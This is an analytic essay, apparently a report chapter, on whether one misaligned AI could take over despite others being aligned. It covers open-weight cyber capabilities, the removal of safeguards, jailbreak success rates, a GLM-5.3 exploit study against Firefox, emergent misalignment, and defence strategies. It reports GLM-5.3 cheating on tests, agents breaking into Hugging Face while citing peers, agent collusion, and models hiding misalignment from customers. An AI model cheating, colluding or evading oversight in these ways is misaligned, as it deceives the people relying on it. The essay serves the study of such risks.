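In April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and restricted access to it because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. In July open-weight models were still well short of that capability, and AISI wrote that its results could not predict whether they would make the same jump. CAISI used ExploitBench, in which models try to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks and earn partial credit for progress. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 earned 21 per cent of the available credit and Mythos Preview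 earned 57 per cent. British and American government testers also examined Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it did not achieve the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws.

In August, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested it for Anthropic and concluded that models with similar abilities to Mythos Preview had arrived five months after it. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Vonk also reports that, on a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 fully took over a program's execution in 4 per cent, Mythos Preview in 6 per cent and GLM-5.2 in none.

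Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued that the spread of such abilities is dangerous, so its choice of comparison deserves some caution. Epoch's broader cyber index puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. But even the longer estimate would give defenders little time. The skill also appeared quite suddenly in open-weight models, so someone watching the previous model would have had little warning.

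This evidence supports the view that many groups will be able to run and modify a dangerous model if somebody publishes one. It gives less support to the view that many will be able to train one from scratch, because the strongest open-weight models come from a handful of companies. Those companies can also choose not to publish. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for a time because of the cyber risk and first offered the model to selected security partners. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, found in November 2025 that Alibaba had published many models but kept its best one private. However, developers have a commercial reason to keep publishing, since many American companies already build on Chinese models.

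Nobody has yet published a model capable of taking over the world, so applying these lags to one is an extrapolation. A government or company might guard such a model much more carefully, but it would take only one publisher to make it available to everyone.

### What it costs to use a given ability

Even when a model's weights are free, someone has to pay for the machines that run them, but that cost is falling. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year.

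For example, in October 2026 Epoch's researchers found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per Firefox release. If that cost fell 13-fold a year, like the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, it would be about $77 after one year and $6 after two. The cost of building attacks might not follow the average, and the rate might change, but an amount that only a determined attacker would spend now could soon be trivial.

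This 13-fold yearly drop is in the cost of using a model, and the cost of training one may not fall as fast. A company that has spent a fortune on training can sell access for a few cents to customers who could not have trained the model themselves.

Open-weight models are often cheaper to use than closed models of similar ability. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, at the developers' advertised prices. In a second pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, cost 28 cents.

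The largest open-weight models still need powerful hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on some of Nvidia's top data-centre chips, which most people would have to rent. A company that rents out chips can in principle notice what its customers are doing and refuse to serve them. However, Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the leading models' performance within a year or less. After that, people can run a similarly capable model at home, where no company can refuse them service. Lower hardware requirements would also help an escaped AI system, because it could run more copies of itself on whatever compute it obtained.

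### Whether safeguards come with the weights

Anyone who downloads a model clearly gets its capabilities. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested whether they also get safeguards. It gave GLM-5.2 offensive cyber tasks and biology tasks with both good and bad uses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the leading American models on these tasks, and it refused none of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the cyber test on it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". A slightly weaker model may be more dangerous than a stronger one if it helps anyone who asks.

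Despite SaferAI's result, GLM-5.2 does refuse some requests. It turned down most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests that CAISI wrote, even when testers added a publicly known trick for getting round refusals. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for working attacks without mentioning a malicious purpose. Security professionals build such attacks to check their own defences, so the request alone does not show who is asking or why. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

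The results of these comparisons depend partly on where each model ran. CAISI tested the American models as the public uses them, including any filters their developers had added. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines without added filters, so those results reflect only the model's trained behaviour. A stolen copy of a closed American model would also lack its developer's filters and might behave much more like GLM-5.2.

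Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 are less favourable to Z.ai. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200. The nonprofit FAR.AI also found hundreds of ways round the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the developers of closed models can fix such weaknesses for all users at once.

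Casper and colleagues report that developers have adapted thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards.

### Safeguards meant to survive further training

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that remain in place after someone else trains the model further. One approach, unlearning, uses extra training to suppress a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. In another, the developer repeatedly simulates a hostile user's training and adjusts the weights to make that training less effective.

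Researchers can measure a safeguard by how many steps of further training it survives, where each step slightly adjusts the model's weights. A review by Casper and colleagues found that hostile training repeatedly undid the best ordinary safety methods within dozens of steps. Researchers who design special defences often report that these withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other teams attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred steps.

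The designers probably test their defences too narrowly. They tend to train a model against a few attacks, and a defence that works against those can fail when the attacker chooses different settings or examples. Defences that withstand attacks for longer usually damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, so developers have good reason not to use them.

Even a few thousand steps of further training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make undoing them burdensome. They are not sure that anyone can make it burdensome enough to matter.

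### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A more promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data. A safeguard added after training hides knowledge that is still in the weights. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to teach it from scratch.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents that might help someone make a biological weapon, then trained several models on the remaining data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The researchers then trained the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and they did no worse on unrelated subjects. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training.

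The filtered models could still answer dangerous questions if given a textbook or paper containing the answer, and many models can now search the web. The filter also removed many harmless documents. OpenAI's researchers found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, which suggests that the details of the method matter a lot. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it covers a whole field of science or engineering. It has not produced lasting results for narrower scientific topics, or for simple tendencies such as refusing harmful requests.

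Filtering is even harder to apply to cyber skills, because a model that can find and fix security flaws knows much of what an attacker needs. The same difficulty applies to takeover, because an AI would probably need programming, planning and persuasion to seize power, and few customers would want a model that was bad at all three. Filtering could make open-weight models less useful to someone building a biological weapon, but it is unlikely to make a generally capable model incapable of taking over.

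### Refusing requests and having no harmful aims

Most of this evidence is about whether models refuse harmful requests. The weakest-link argument depends more on whether a model has harmful aims of its own, and its refusals may not show this. A model that helps anyone with anything might have no aims beyond doing what its user asks, in which case the danger would be misuse. Another model might decline every request for a weapon and still deceive its developer to score well on a test.

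GLM-5.3 has weak refusals, and it also broke instructions in tests by the security company Irregular, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Cheating of this kind shows that the model does not always do what people ask, but is a long way from seeking power. Closed models cheat too, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, shows more directly that a model's refusals and its aims can change independently. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The resulting model gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave people. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were disturbing. A second model,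 trained to comply with harmful requests, refused much less often than the first but was much less likely to express hostile aims.

This gives some reason to hope that good aims could survive in copies stripped of their refusals. People who remove refusals usually want a model that does what they tell it, and they have no obvious reason to give it ambitions of its own. But nobody has shown that good aims do survive. The research on durable safeguards mostly tests whether a model will help with dangerous tasks, and provides little evidence about what it would do if left to itself.

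Accidents are a more likely cause of trouble. The users who trained GPT-4o on insecure code in Betley's experiment did so deliberately, but a company might do something similar by mistake if it trained a model on badly written code. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training through small, apparently harmless changes, which standard tests often failed to detect.

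Rare accidents matter more when there are many modified models. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025. If each had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of acquiring dangerous aims, the chance that at least one would acquire them would be about 86 per cent, by the formula given earlier for independent builders. But most of those models are far too weak to threaten anyone, and models derived from the same original are likely to share its traits, so their risks are probably not independent. The calculation would matter more if thousands of people were modifying a model capable of a takeover.

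A group that trains a model from scratch does not inherit any alignment. It can use published alignment methods, which spread like other research, but it has to choose to. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, seven of the eight developers had published the weights of at least one model. None of those models had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

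## Whether aligned systems could protect people from misaligned ones

According to the weakest-link argument, one misaligned AI system could take over even if nearly all the others were aligned. This is true only if the aligned systems, and the people using them, fail to stop it. They could try in three different ways.

The most ambitious proposal is a pivotal act, in which one aligned AI does something so drastic that nobody else can build a dangerous rival afterwards. A state could instead ban dangerous AI and use aligned systems to catch anyone who breaks the ban. In ordinary defence, dangerous rivals still exist, but many people and companies run aligned systems that repair software, watch for attacks and fight back. Unlike a pivotal act, which only has to work once, ordinary defence has to keep working for as long as anybody can build a misaligned system.

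### Pivotal acts

In a list of reasons for expecting disaster, published on the website of his institute, MIRI, Yudkowsky explains why he thinks a pivotal act would be necessary. He expects that two years after the leading group becomes able to destroy the world, five other groups will be able to as well. He argues that the leader therefore can't protect people just by building an AI too weak to be dangerous, because such an AI, like a sponge, would not stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

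His usual example of a large enough act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that run most AI, by sending out microscopic machines to find and destroy them. He doesn't recommend this. He thinks every act that would work is too controversial for respectable discussion, so he chose one that slightly overstates the power required. The example tests whether an alignment method would work on a system powerful enough to carry out the act. Such a system could also kill everyone, and only its alignment would stop it. Other people would notice if anyone practised the act a thousand times first, so the system would have to behave well in conditions very unlike its training.

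In one sense this answers the weakest-link argument, because a single aligned system would stop all misaligned ones. But Yudkowsky thinks researchers are nowhere near achieving the degree of alignment this would take. He also thinks no easier act exists. People have looked for something a safe, weak system could do to stop all rivals, and have not found it. If it were that easy, he argues, people could do it now without waiting for AI.

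This reasoning mostly applies to a company acting against everyone else's wishes. Governments can already seize chips and close data centres, so an AI that helped willing governments could be much less powerful. A company that disabled its rivals by force would also be seizing power over everyone else, which comes close to what Barten calls a coup.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Ordinary defence looks more promising if most of the world's AI is aligned. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), alignment researcher Paul Christiano offers a reason to expect this majority to keep its position. He considers the assumption that whatever a misaligned AI could do to gain lasting influence, people with aligned AI and similar resources could do something comparable and gain about as much.

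Suppose misaligned systems hold 10 per cent of the world's resources, such as money and compute, and aligned systems hold the other 90. The aligned systems then amount to nine groups, each with as many resources as the misaligned group. If all ten groups can use the same strategies equally well, each can expect to end up with a tenth of the influence, so the nine aligned groups together can expect to keep about 90 per cent. They might do better by joining forces.

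The 90 per cent is an average. If the contest can have only one winner, the same calculation gives the misaligned group a 10 per cent chance of taking everything. Either way, moving more resources to aligned systems helps roughly in proportion. Yudkowsky denies that partial efforts bring proportionate benefits, so the choice between the two views depends on where the assumption behind the calculation fails.

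The calculation treats influence as a fixed total for the groups to divide, so it breaks down if one group can cheaply destroy much of what the others have. Suppose a misaligned AI could release an engineered disease for a million dollars, and protecting everyone would cost a trillion. People with aligned AI could release a disease too, but copying the attack wouldn't protect anyone from it.

A misaligned system may also accept damage that people will not. It doesn't need food or clean air, so it could threaten to poison both, and people who want their families to survive might give in. They could not make the same threat back, because the AI would have much less to lose.

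Aligned systems also have owners, who may need time to approve a plan. Owners make mistakes, and a system that respects their wishes will act on some of them. Most people would rather spend part of their money on living well now than put all of it into gaining influence over the distant future, while a misaligned AI could save everything. These handicaps could slowly reduce aligned systems' share of resources even if nobody attacks. Protection could fail faster if one AI secretly improved itself until it was far more capable than the rest, because the others could not carry out its strategies even if they saw them.

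However, strong defenders might deter a misaligned system from attacking. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, discuss Sharadin's objection that seizing power has drawbacks as well as benefits, so an AI with an unintended goal might settle for much less. They reply that a sufficiently superior AI would find it easy to overpower humanity, so the drawbacks would be small. That is a good reply if the AI faces only people, but an attempt against thousands of aligned systems of similar ability could easily fail and lead to the AI's deletion.

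### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument that defence could fail. He imagines that, after the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. In his scenario, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass.

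Governments might close physics departments and confiscate glass, but somebody would leak or rediscover the method, and pieces of glass would lie around for years. People who wanted money or revenge, or were merely curious, would destroy many cities. Nearly everyone who owned a battery would be peaceful, but that would hardly matter, because they couldn't use their batteries to stop a nuclear explosion.

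Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, and the world cannot reliably solve problems that require all states to cooperate. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

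A misaligned AI could play the same role as one of these destructive people. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of such people might reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many it would take to cause one. It might take one or many thousands, and he treats each factor of ten as about equally likely. Halving a number changes it by about 0.3 of a factor of ten. If, for illustration, the number required could lie anywhere in a range of six factors of ten, the chance that halving makes the difference is 0.3 ÷ 6, or 5 per cent.

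If thousands of groups could run a dangerous AI, aligning half of their systems might therefore achieve very little. Bostrom makes an exception for technologies that only a small, identifiable group can use at first, such as the staff of one type of laboratory. Screening those people could reduce the risk considerably for several years. The leading AI companies are such a group, which is another reason to expect alignment to help most with the first dangerous systems.

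Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he doubts that technology is making easy mass destruction more likely and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

AI also differs from the imaginary bomb because defenders can use it too. Bostrom accepts that a period of vulnerability can end when protection becomes affordable, and he favours developing protective technologies before the destructive ones they guard against. Companies tried almost exactly this approach with software security in 2026.

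### Attack and defence in software

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of trusted organisations, which found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

One of those organisations was Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. Software companies had long accepted that they could not remove every flaw, and tried to make attacks too expensive for all but the richest attackers. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders now "have a chance to win, decisively". A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the developer has a fix.

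This optimism is reasonable because a given version of a program contains a limited number of flaws, and once somebody repairs one, attackers can't use it against updated copies. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) also argues that the technology favours defenders, if they can get repairs to users quickly.

Epoch AI's Firefox study tested what happens during the patch gap, the time between a repair becoming public and users receiving it. Mozilla publishes its code, so anyone can see a repair before it reaches users. An attacker can work out the flaw from the repair and use it against people who are still running the old version. Doing this used to take a lot of time and expertise.

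In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave this task to the open-weight model GLM-5.3. They set it up as an unskilled attacker with little money might, using only information that was public when each version came out. The model had up to 48 hours per attempt, and its fastest success took 12 hours. It built web pages that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. An attacker could use this to steal passwords.

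The attacks worked on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. They cost about $1,000 each, excluding most of the research. The team spent more than $100,000 altogether, including on preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. The researchers described the task as a security exercise, as a real attacker could have done. The model did not refuse, and none of the companies supplying it blocked the work.

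The attacks on the newest versions relied on an unpublished flaw as well as a published repair. The researchers reported the flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in the next release, on 27 October. This should make similar attacks harder. Attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed, even though the team spent about $100,000 on them. Ament and colleagues caution that a better model or better instructions might succeed, and they make no claim about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall.

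Keeping the code secret may not solve the problem. In tests at Anthropic, Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also built complete attacks from 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, although Microsoft does not publish that code. Each fix can therefore help attackers until users install it, and AI is producing many fixes. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to release them, and release them sooner. Firefox and Chrome already release updates every week, but a week is still longer than GLM-5.3 took.

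The best practical evidence comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which uses records of all publicly disclosed software flaws to study Project Glasswing. The large American technology firms with access to Mythos Preview more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it, and still repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers used within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.

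That last figure overstates the benefit, because the number of flaws that attackers used did not change. If a firm discloses three times as many flaws and attackers still use the same number, the share they use falls by two thirds. So the study does not show that attackers succeeded less often. But the biggest worry about the patch gap is that attackers will take advantage of extra disclosures, and the study does show that they failed to do so. Mosk also found that independent researchers, who are paid for reporting flaws, moved some of their effort to other firms' software, so firms without access may have benefited a little too.

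These firms had a large advantage because they received the model months before attackers could download anything similar. By the autumn, attackers had caught up somewhat. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that Google and its security firm Mandiant had found attackers using AI at machine speed, including one system that exploited already patched flaws without any human input. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cyber skills, so defenders who get new models first have about half a year to use them.

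The evidence from software therefore counts against the blanket claim that aligned systems won't stop misaligned ones. Defenders can win where they find flaws first and deliver repairs quickly. But old hospital and factory computers often go years without updates, and nobody can immunize people against a new disease in a week. A misaligned AI could choose the kind of attack people were least prepared for. Still, taking over the world would require a long series of successful attacks, and defenders would have chances to respond after each one.

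### Hardening society

In 2023 Barten expected attack to beat defence. In a later post on hardening society against takeover, he took defence more seriously but was still far from convinced. He was responding to the RAND researchers who are optimistic about protecting infrastructure.

Barten recalls Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments, in which Yudkowsky played a superintelligent AI and tried, often successfully, to talk another person into letting it out of confinement. Many people in AI safety concluded that containment was hopeless and turned to alignment. Barten notes that the human guard sometimes won, and that RAND proposes to stop the AI at a different point, when it tries to do harm.

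He is unimpressed by most of the safeguards RAND lists. One is to keep important computers off the internet, but the Stuxnet virus reached computers that were offline. Another is encryption, which fails if the AI can trick or persuade someone into giving it the key. He also thinks RAND's plan to keep re-examining security could take years, which people may not have.

He is more hopeful about requiring several people to approve anything dangerous. If an AI has a 20 per cent chance of persuading any one guard and must persuade five independently, its chance of success is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. These numbers are only an illustration, and the guards may not be independent, because the AI would be talking to all five and a lie or threat that works on one may well work on the others.

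The biggest difficulty is how much there is to protect. Barten suggests that an AI might kill 1 per cent of the world's people and frighten the rest into submission. To prevent that, people would have to secure nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, food and water supplies, power stations, and growing numbers of self-driving cars. Even then, an AI that developed new science might build a weapon nobody had prepared for.

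Barten still thinks the work is worthwhile, mainly because it would protect people from anyone's AI, including open-weight models whose alignment somebody has removed. He says he would be considerably less worried about extinction if researchers and policymakers of RAND's standing took takeover seriously and began reducing the number of people with access to dangerous weapons.

### Enforcement by a state

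If nobody can build a good enough defence, the remaining option is to stop people from building dangerous systems. Bostrom similarly thinks that protecting a vulnerable world in general would take extremely effective policing within states and much stronger cooperation between them.

To show what such policing might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He estimates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, covering everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world output. He doesn't recommend the system, and he leaves most objections aside because they are already well known.

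A state might not need to watch everyone to control AI. Training a leading system takes many chips and a lot of electricity, which are easier to detect than a battery and some glass. Aligned AI could help inspectors search sales records for missing chips, look for hidden data centres and examine suspicious models. Barten thought an aligned AI might reduce the risk somewhat in this way. Officials could check its findings before acting, so even an AI far weaker than one able to burn all GPUs could be useful.

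The difficulty would grow as AI became cheaper to train and run. If home computers could eventually run an AI capable of a takeover, searching for large data centres would no longer be enough, and governments might be tempted by something much closer to Bostrom's system. Whoever controlled the AI running such a system would have enormous power over everyone else.

### When aligned systems obey the wrong people

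All three kinds of protection depend on what the owners of aligned systems want. In his post *If we solve alignment do we die anyway*, Seth Herd warns that an owner will sooner or later order an obedient system to improve itself in secret and seize control. Herd thinks that if AI improves fairly gradually, a pivotal act would be risky or bloody, so the first owners would probably hesitate and more people would acquire such systems.

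Herd also thinks that whoever attacks first would probably win, so waiting is dangerous even for owners who want peace. Ordinary rivals can learn to cooperate because they deal with one another repeatedly and can punish anyone who cheats, but a successful first strike would leave nobody able to punish the attacker. The most ruthless owner would therefore have an advantage, and the result could be extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

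The best reply is that this outcome is easy to foresee. Herd himself came to think that the first groups to control such an AI would probably try to stop it from spreading, even at considerable risk. His argument also assumes that an attacker can prepare in secret. If self-improvement takes a lot of compute, the other owners might notice it in time and act together.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make a more general argument about AI that surpasses people at virtually every intellectual task. Such an AI may take over if it is misaligned, but if it does what its users want, the users may take over instead, and the authors doubt that anyone can be trusted with so much power. Progress on alignment makes AI more useful to a would-be dictator, who has little use for a system that won't reliably carry out plans. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly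 increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. This resembles Nielsen's view that the main danger is the power AI confers.

They argue that the conflict is not inevitable, because researchers could in principle align AI in ways that don't make misuse easier. They also recommend making systems more robust, controlling them by other means and, above all, governing them well. For example, a developer might train a system to help with most things but never to help anyone seize power illegally. That could work while the developer controls the weights, but it would be less effective if the weights were released or stolen.

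Misuse also affects how the strategy-stealing assumption applies, because aligned systems protect people only if enough of their owners want them to. If 90 per cent of the world's AI does exactly what its owners want, but half of that AI belongs to people who want to dominate everyone else, only 45 per cent of the world's AI is available for defence.

### When aligned systems go wrong together

Even if their owners mean well, AI systems could behave worse as a group than they do separately. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that aligned parts need not make an aligned whole. If this is right, people could not rely on a large group of defending systems just because each had passed its tests.

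He cites several experiments. De Marzo and colleagues counted agents as aligned if they followed their default opinion, and found that pressure to conform could drive a whole population to the opposite one. Shen and colleagues built organisations of agents from models trained to follow the written principles of Anthropic's Claude. The organisations achieved business goals more effectively than single agents, but their solutions were less ethical. Nakamura and colleagues let agents with a shared goal talk privately, and the agents sometimes began to pursue conflicting goals without being told to.

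Defending agents might ignore an attack because the agents around them were ignoring it. Großmann quotes similar reasoning from an agent that took part in the break-in at Hugging Face: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". If the defending agents were all copies of one model, they might also share a weakness that an attacker could use against all of them.

The experiments are not strong enough evidence to support the argument. Großmann acknowledges that they use different definitions of alignment, and that none shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Agents that talked about collusion did not always collude. An organisation that acts unethically in business is also very different from one that lets an AI take over the world.

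One reply is to align groups of agents as well as individual systems, by training and testing agents together. Großmann agrees this is important, but says the same problem arises when those groups deal with people, companies and governments. Another reply is that alignment only has to prevent catastrophes, not every bad effect of AI. He answers that nobody can identify all the routes to catastrophe in advance, since small changes can have large effects in a complex society.

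That is a good reason to keep watching systems after release, as Großmann recommends, but it does not make alignment useless for defence. He calls alignment an important form of risk control. Defenders could also reduce the risk of failing together by using models from several developers and by having some agents check for attacks without seeing what the others have decided.

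## Whether customers and competition reward alignment

Aligned systems have a better chance of holding off misaligned ones if nearly every builder aligns its systems. Most builders are companies, and their customers generally want products that work as intended. If this demand were enough to make every company align its systems, governments would have little left to enforce, and the weakest-link argument would lose its premise that some builders won't align theirs.

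### Three versions of "alignment by default"

Some people expect "alignment by default", meaning that AI will turn out aligned without unusual effort. In 2026 a writer on the forum LessWrong distinguished three versions of this view. The most optimistic is that ordinary training techniques, such as labelling data as well as possible with help from earlier models, will be enough. A weaker version is that companies competing to sell useful and reliable products will find whatever better techniques they need. The weakest is that markets will need help, but only from familiar government tools such as liability law, safety standards and audits.

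The writer gave rough odds of 15 per cent that ordinary techniques are enough, 30 per cent that market pressure is enough where techniques are not, 20 per cent that ordinary government is enough where markets are not, and 35 per cent that something more unusual is needed. The four numbers add up to 100, so they are best read as shares of all the possibilities. On that reading, the writer saw a 45 per cent chance that the world could manage without government help.

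One reader objected that researchers already have an excellent reason not to build something that kills them, whether or not customers care. The reader found it odd to think this incentive would probably fail, yet give customers' preferences so much credit. The writer did not see how the numbers implied that. Perhaps the best answer is that fear of death doesn't fund alignment research, while a company losing customers to a more reliable rival has a reason to hire alignment researchers this year.

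Another reader thought ordinary techniques were more likely to work than markets or governments. This reader argued that regulation, unlike markets, rewards harmless products, but may be too slow if AI improves very quickly. However, an AI that understands the world as people do might also come to share their morals.

Some researchers expect ordinary techniques to be enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, also thinks aligned AI is possible, but he doesn't think companies will achieve it without regulation. A company can satisfy its customers long before it makes its systems millions of times safer, which Russell argues is necessary to bring the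 risk down to what people accept from nuclear reactors.

### Why a company would pay for alignment

One argument for relying on the market is that unreliable agents lose customers. An agent that deletes the wrong database, or reports finishing work it never did, costs its user money, and the user can switch to a competitor. As customers give agents longer tasks and check them less, each mistake becomes more expensive, so customers should be willing to pay more for an agent they can trust. AI companies would then pay for alignment as part of making a good product, much as carmakers pay for good brakes.

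The market has already rewarded one alignment method. In the mid-2010s Christiano developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings. OpenAI used it for ChatGPT, though no law required it to. Earlier chatbots were often offensive. Nielsen notes that RLHF made ChatGPT far more polite, that users, governments and the media overwhelmingly considered this an improvement, and that it played a crucial part in ChatGPT's success.

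In a discussion with Christiano, another researcher argued that the largest technology companies are already trying hard to make their systems do what the companies want, and that there is no economic reason to expect them to stop. On this view, an extra researcher would do more good by working on ways for many AI systems and their owners to get along.

Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment yet, that a research field takes a long time to grow, and that AI might improve too quickly for anyone to catch up at the last minute. He also doubted that customers would demand enough alignment. He thought that, for many purposes, people would be reasonably happy with a misaligned system if it appeared to do a good job, pleased the board and passed the best audits that people could understand.

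### What customers don't pay for

Making a system aligned can cost money, take time or make the system less useful. Researchers call this burden the alignment tax. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) describes how it arises from a shortage of compute. A laboratory uses the same chips to serve customers, develop more capable models and do safety research, so any chips it uses for safety are unavailable for the other two. *To regulate or not* (2019) models an AI race in which developers who follow safety procedures pay a cost that others avoid and also move more slowly.

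The alignment tax can be negative, because aligning a system can earn a company more than it costs. RLHF cost OpenAI money, but it made ChatGPT much easier to sell, so a company interested only in profit would have used it anyway. Market pressure to align a system is weakest where alignment makes it safer without making it more attractive to buyers.

Markets can fail to reward alignment when the harm falls on outsiders. Someone who buys an AI system to write software loses nothing if another customer uses it to attack a hospital. A takeover would harm everyone, including the company responsible, but the company has no commercial reason to count anyone else's losses. Gan calls this the "hazard externality". In a race between three similar laboratories, each counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates for the industry, and none of the danger to everyone else.

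Markets can also fail to reward alignment when customers can't detect misalignment. Customers can check whether a program runs, but not whether the model that wrote it would deceive them if it had more power. If they can't tell a well-aligned model from one that behaves well only when watched, they have no reason to pay more for the well-aligned one, and the company that spent money on aligning it is at a disadvantage. Hidden misalignment may even help sales, because until somebody checks, a model that has learned to convince people it solved a problem will look better than one that admits it failed.

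### A two-company example

Suppose two companies sell similar AI systems, and each must decide whether to take care over alignment. Each company's profit, in invented units, depends on both decisions.

| | If the rival is careful | If the rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A careful company earns | 10 | 4 |
| A careless company earns | 14 | 7 |

A company with a careful rival earns 14 by being careless and 10 by being careful. With a careless rival, it earns 7 by being careless and 4 by being careful. Each company therefore earns more by being careless, whatever the other does, so both are careless and earn 7, although each would earn 10 if both were careful.

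Now suppose a careless company always incurs a penalty. If the penalty is 5, a careless company earns 9 against a careful rival and 2 against a careless one, so being careful is the better choice in both cases. Any penalty above 4 has this effect. With a penalty between 3 and 4, being careful is better only if the rival is careless, so the likely result is one careful company and one careless one. If safety depends on the least careful company, as the weakest-link argument holds, that may be no better than having two careless ones.

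The penalty also has to be larger if the company might escape it. If careless companies are penalized only a quarter of the time, the penalty must be more than 16 to have the same average effect. Courts could impose such a penalty through liability, and customers might impose one by leaving.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models this kind of market discipline. In the model, if people find out that a developer has ignored safety, nobody adopts its products and it earns nothing. If customers in the two-company example discover carelessness with probability *p*, a careless company's expected profit is 14(1 − *p*) against a careful rival and 7(1 − *p*) against a careless one. This assumes, for simplicity, that the rival's profit doesn't change when customers find out.

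A company then does better by being careful if *p* is above 2/7 (about 29 per cent) when its rival is careful, or above 3/7 (about 43 per cent) when its rival is careless. Between those figures, each company does best by copying the other, so the industry could end up with both careful or both careless. This is fairly encouraging, because customers don't need to catch every careless company. But they need to catch carelessness in time, and they are least likely to notice misalignment that a system hides.

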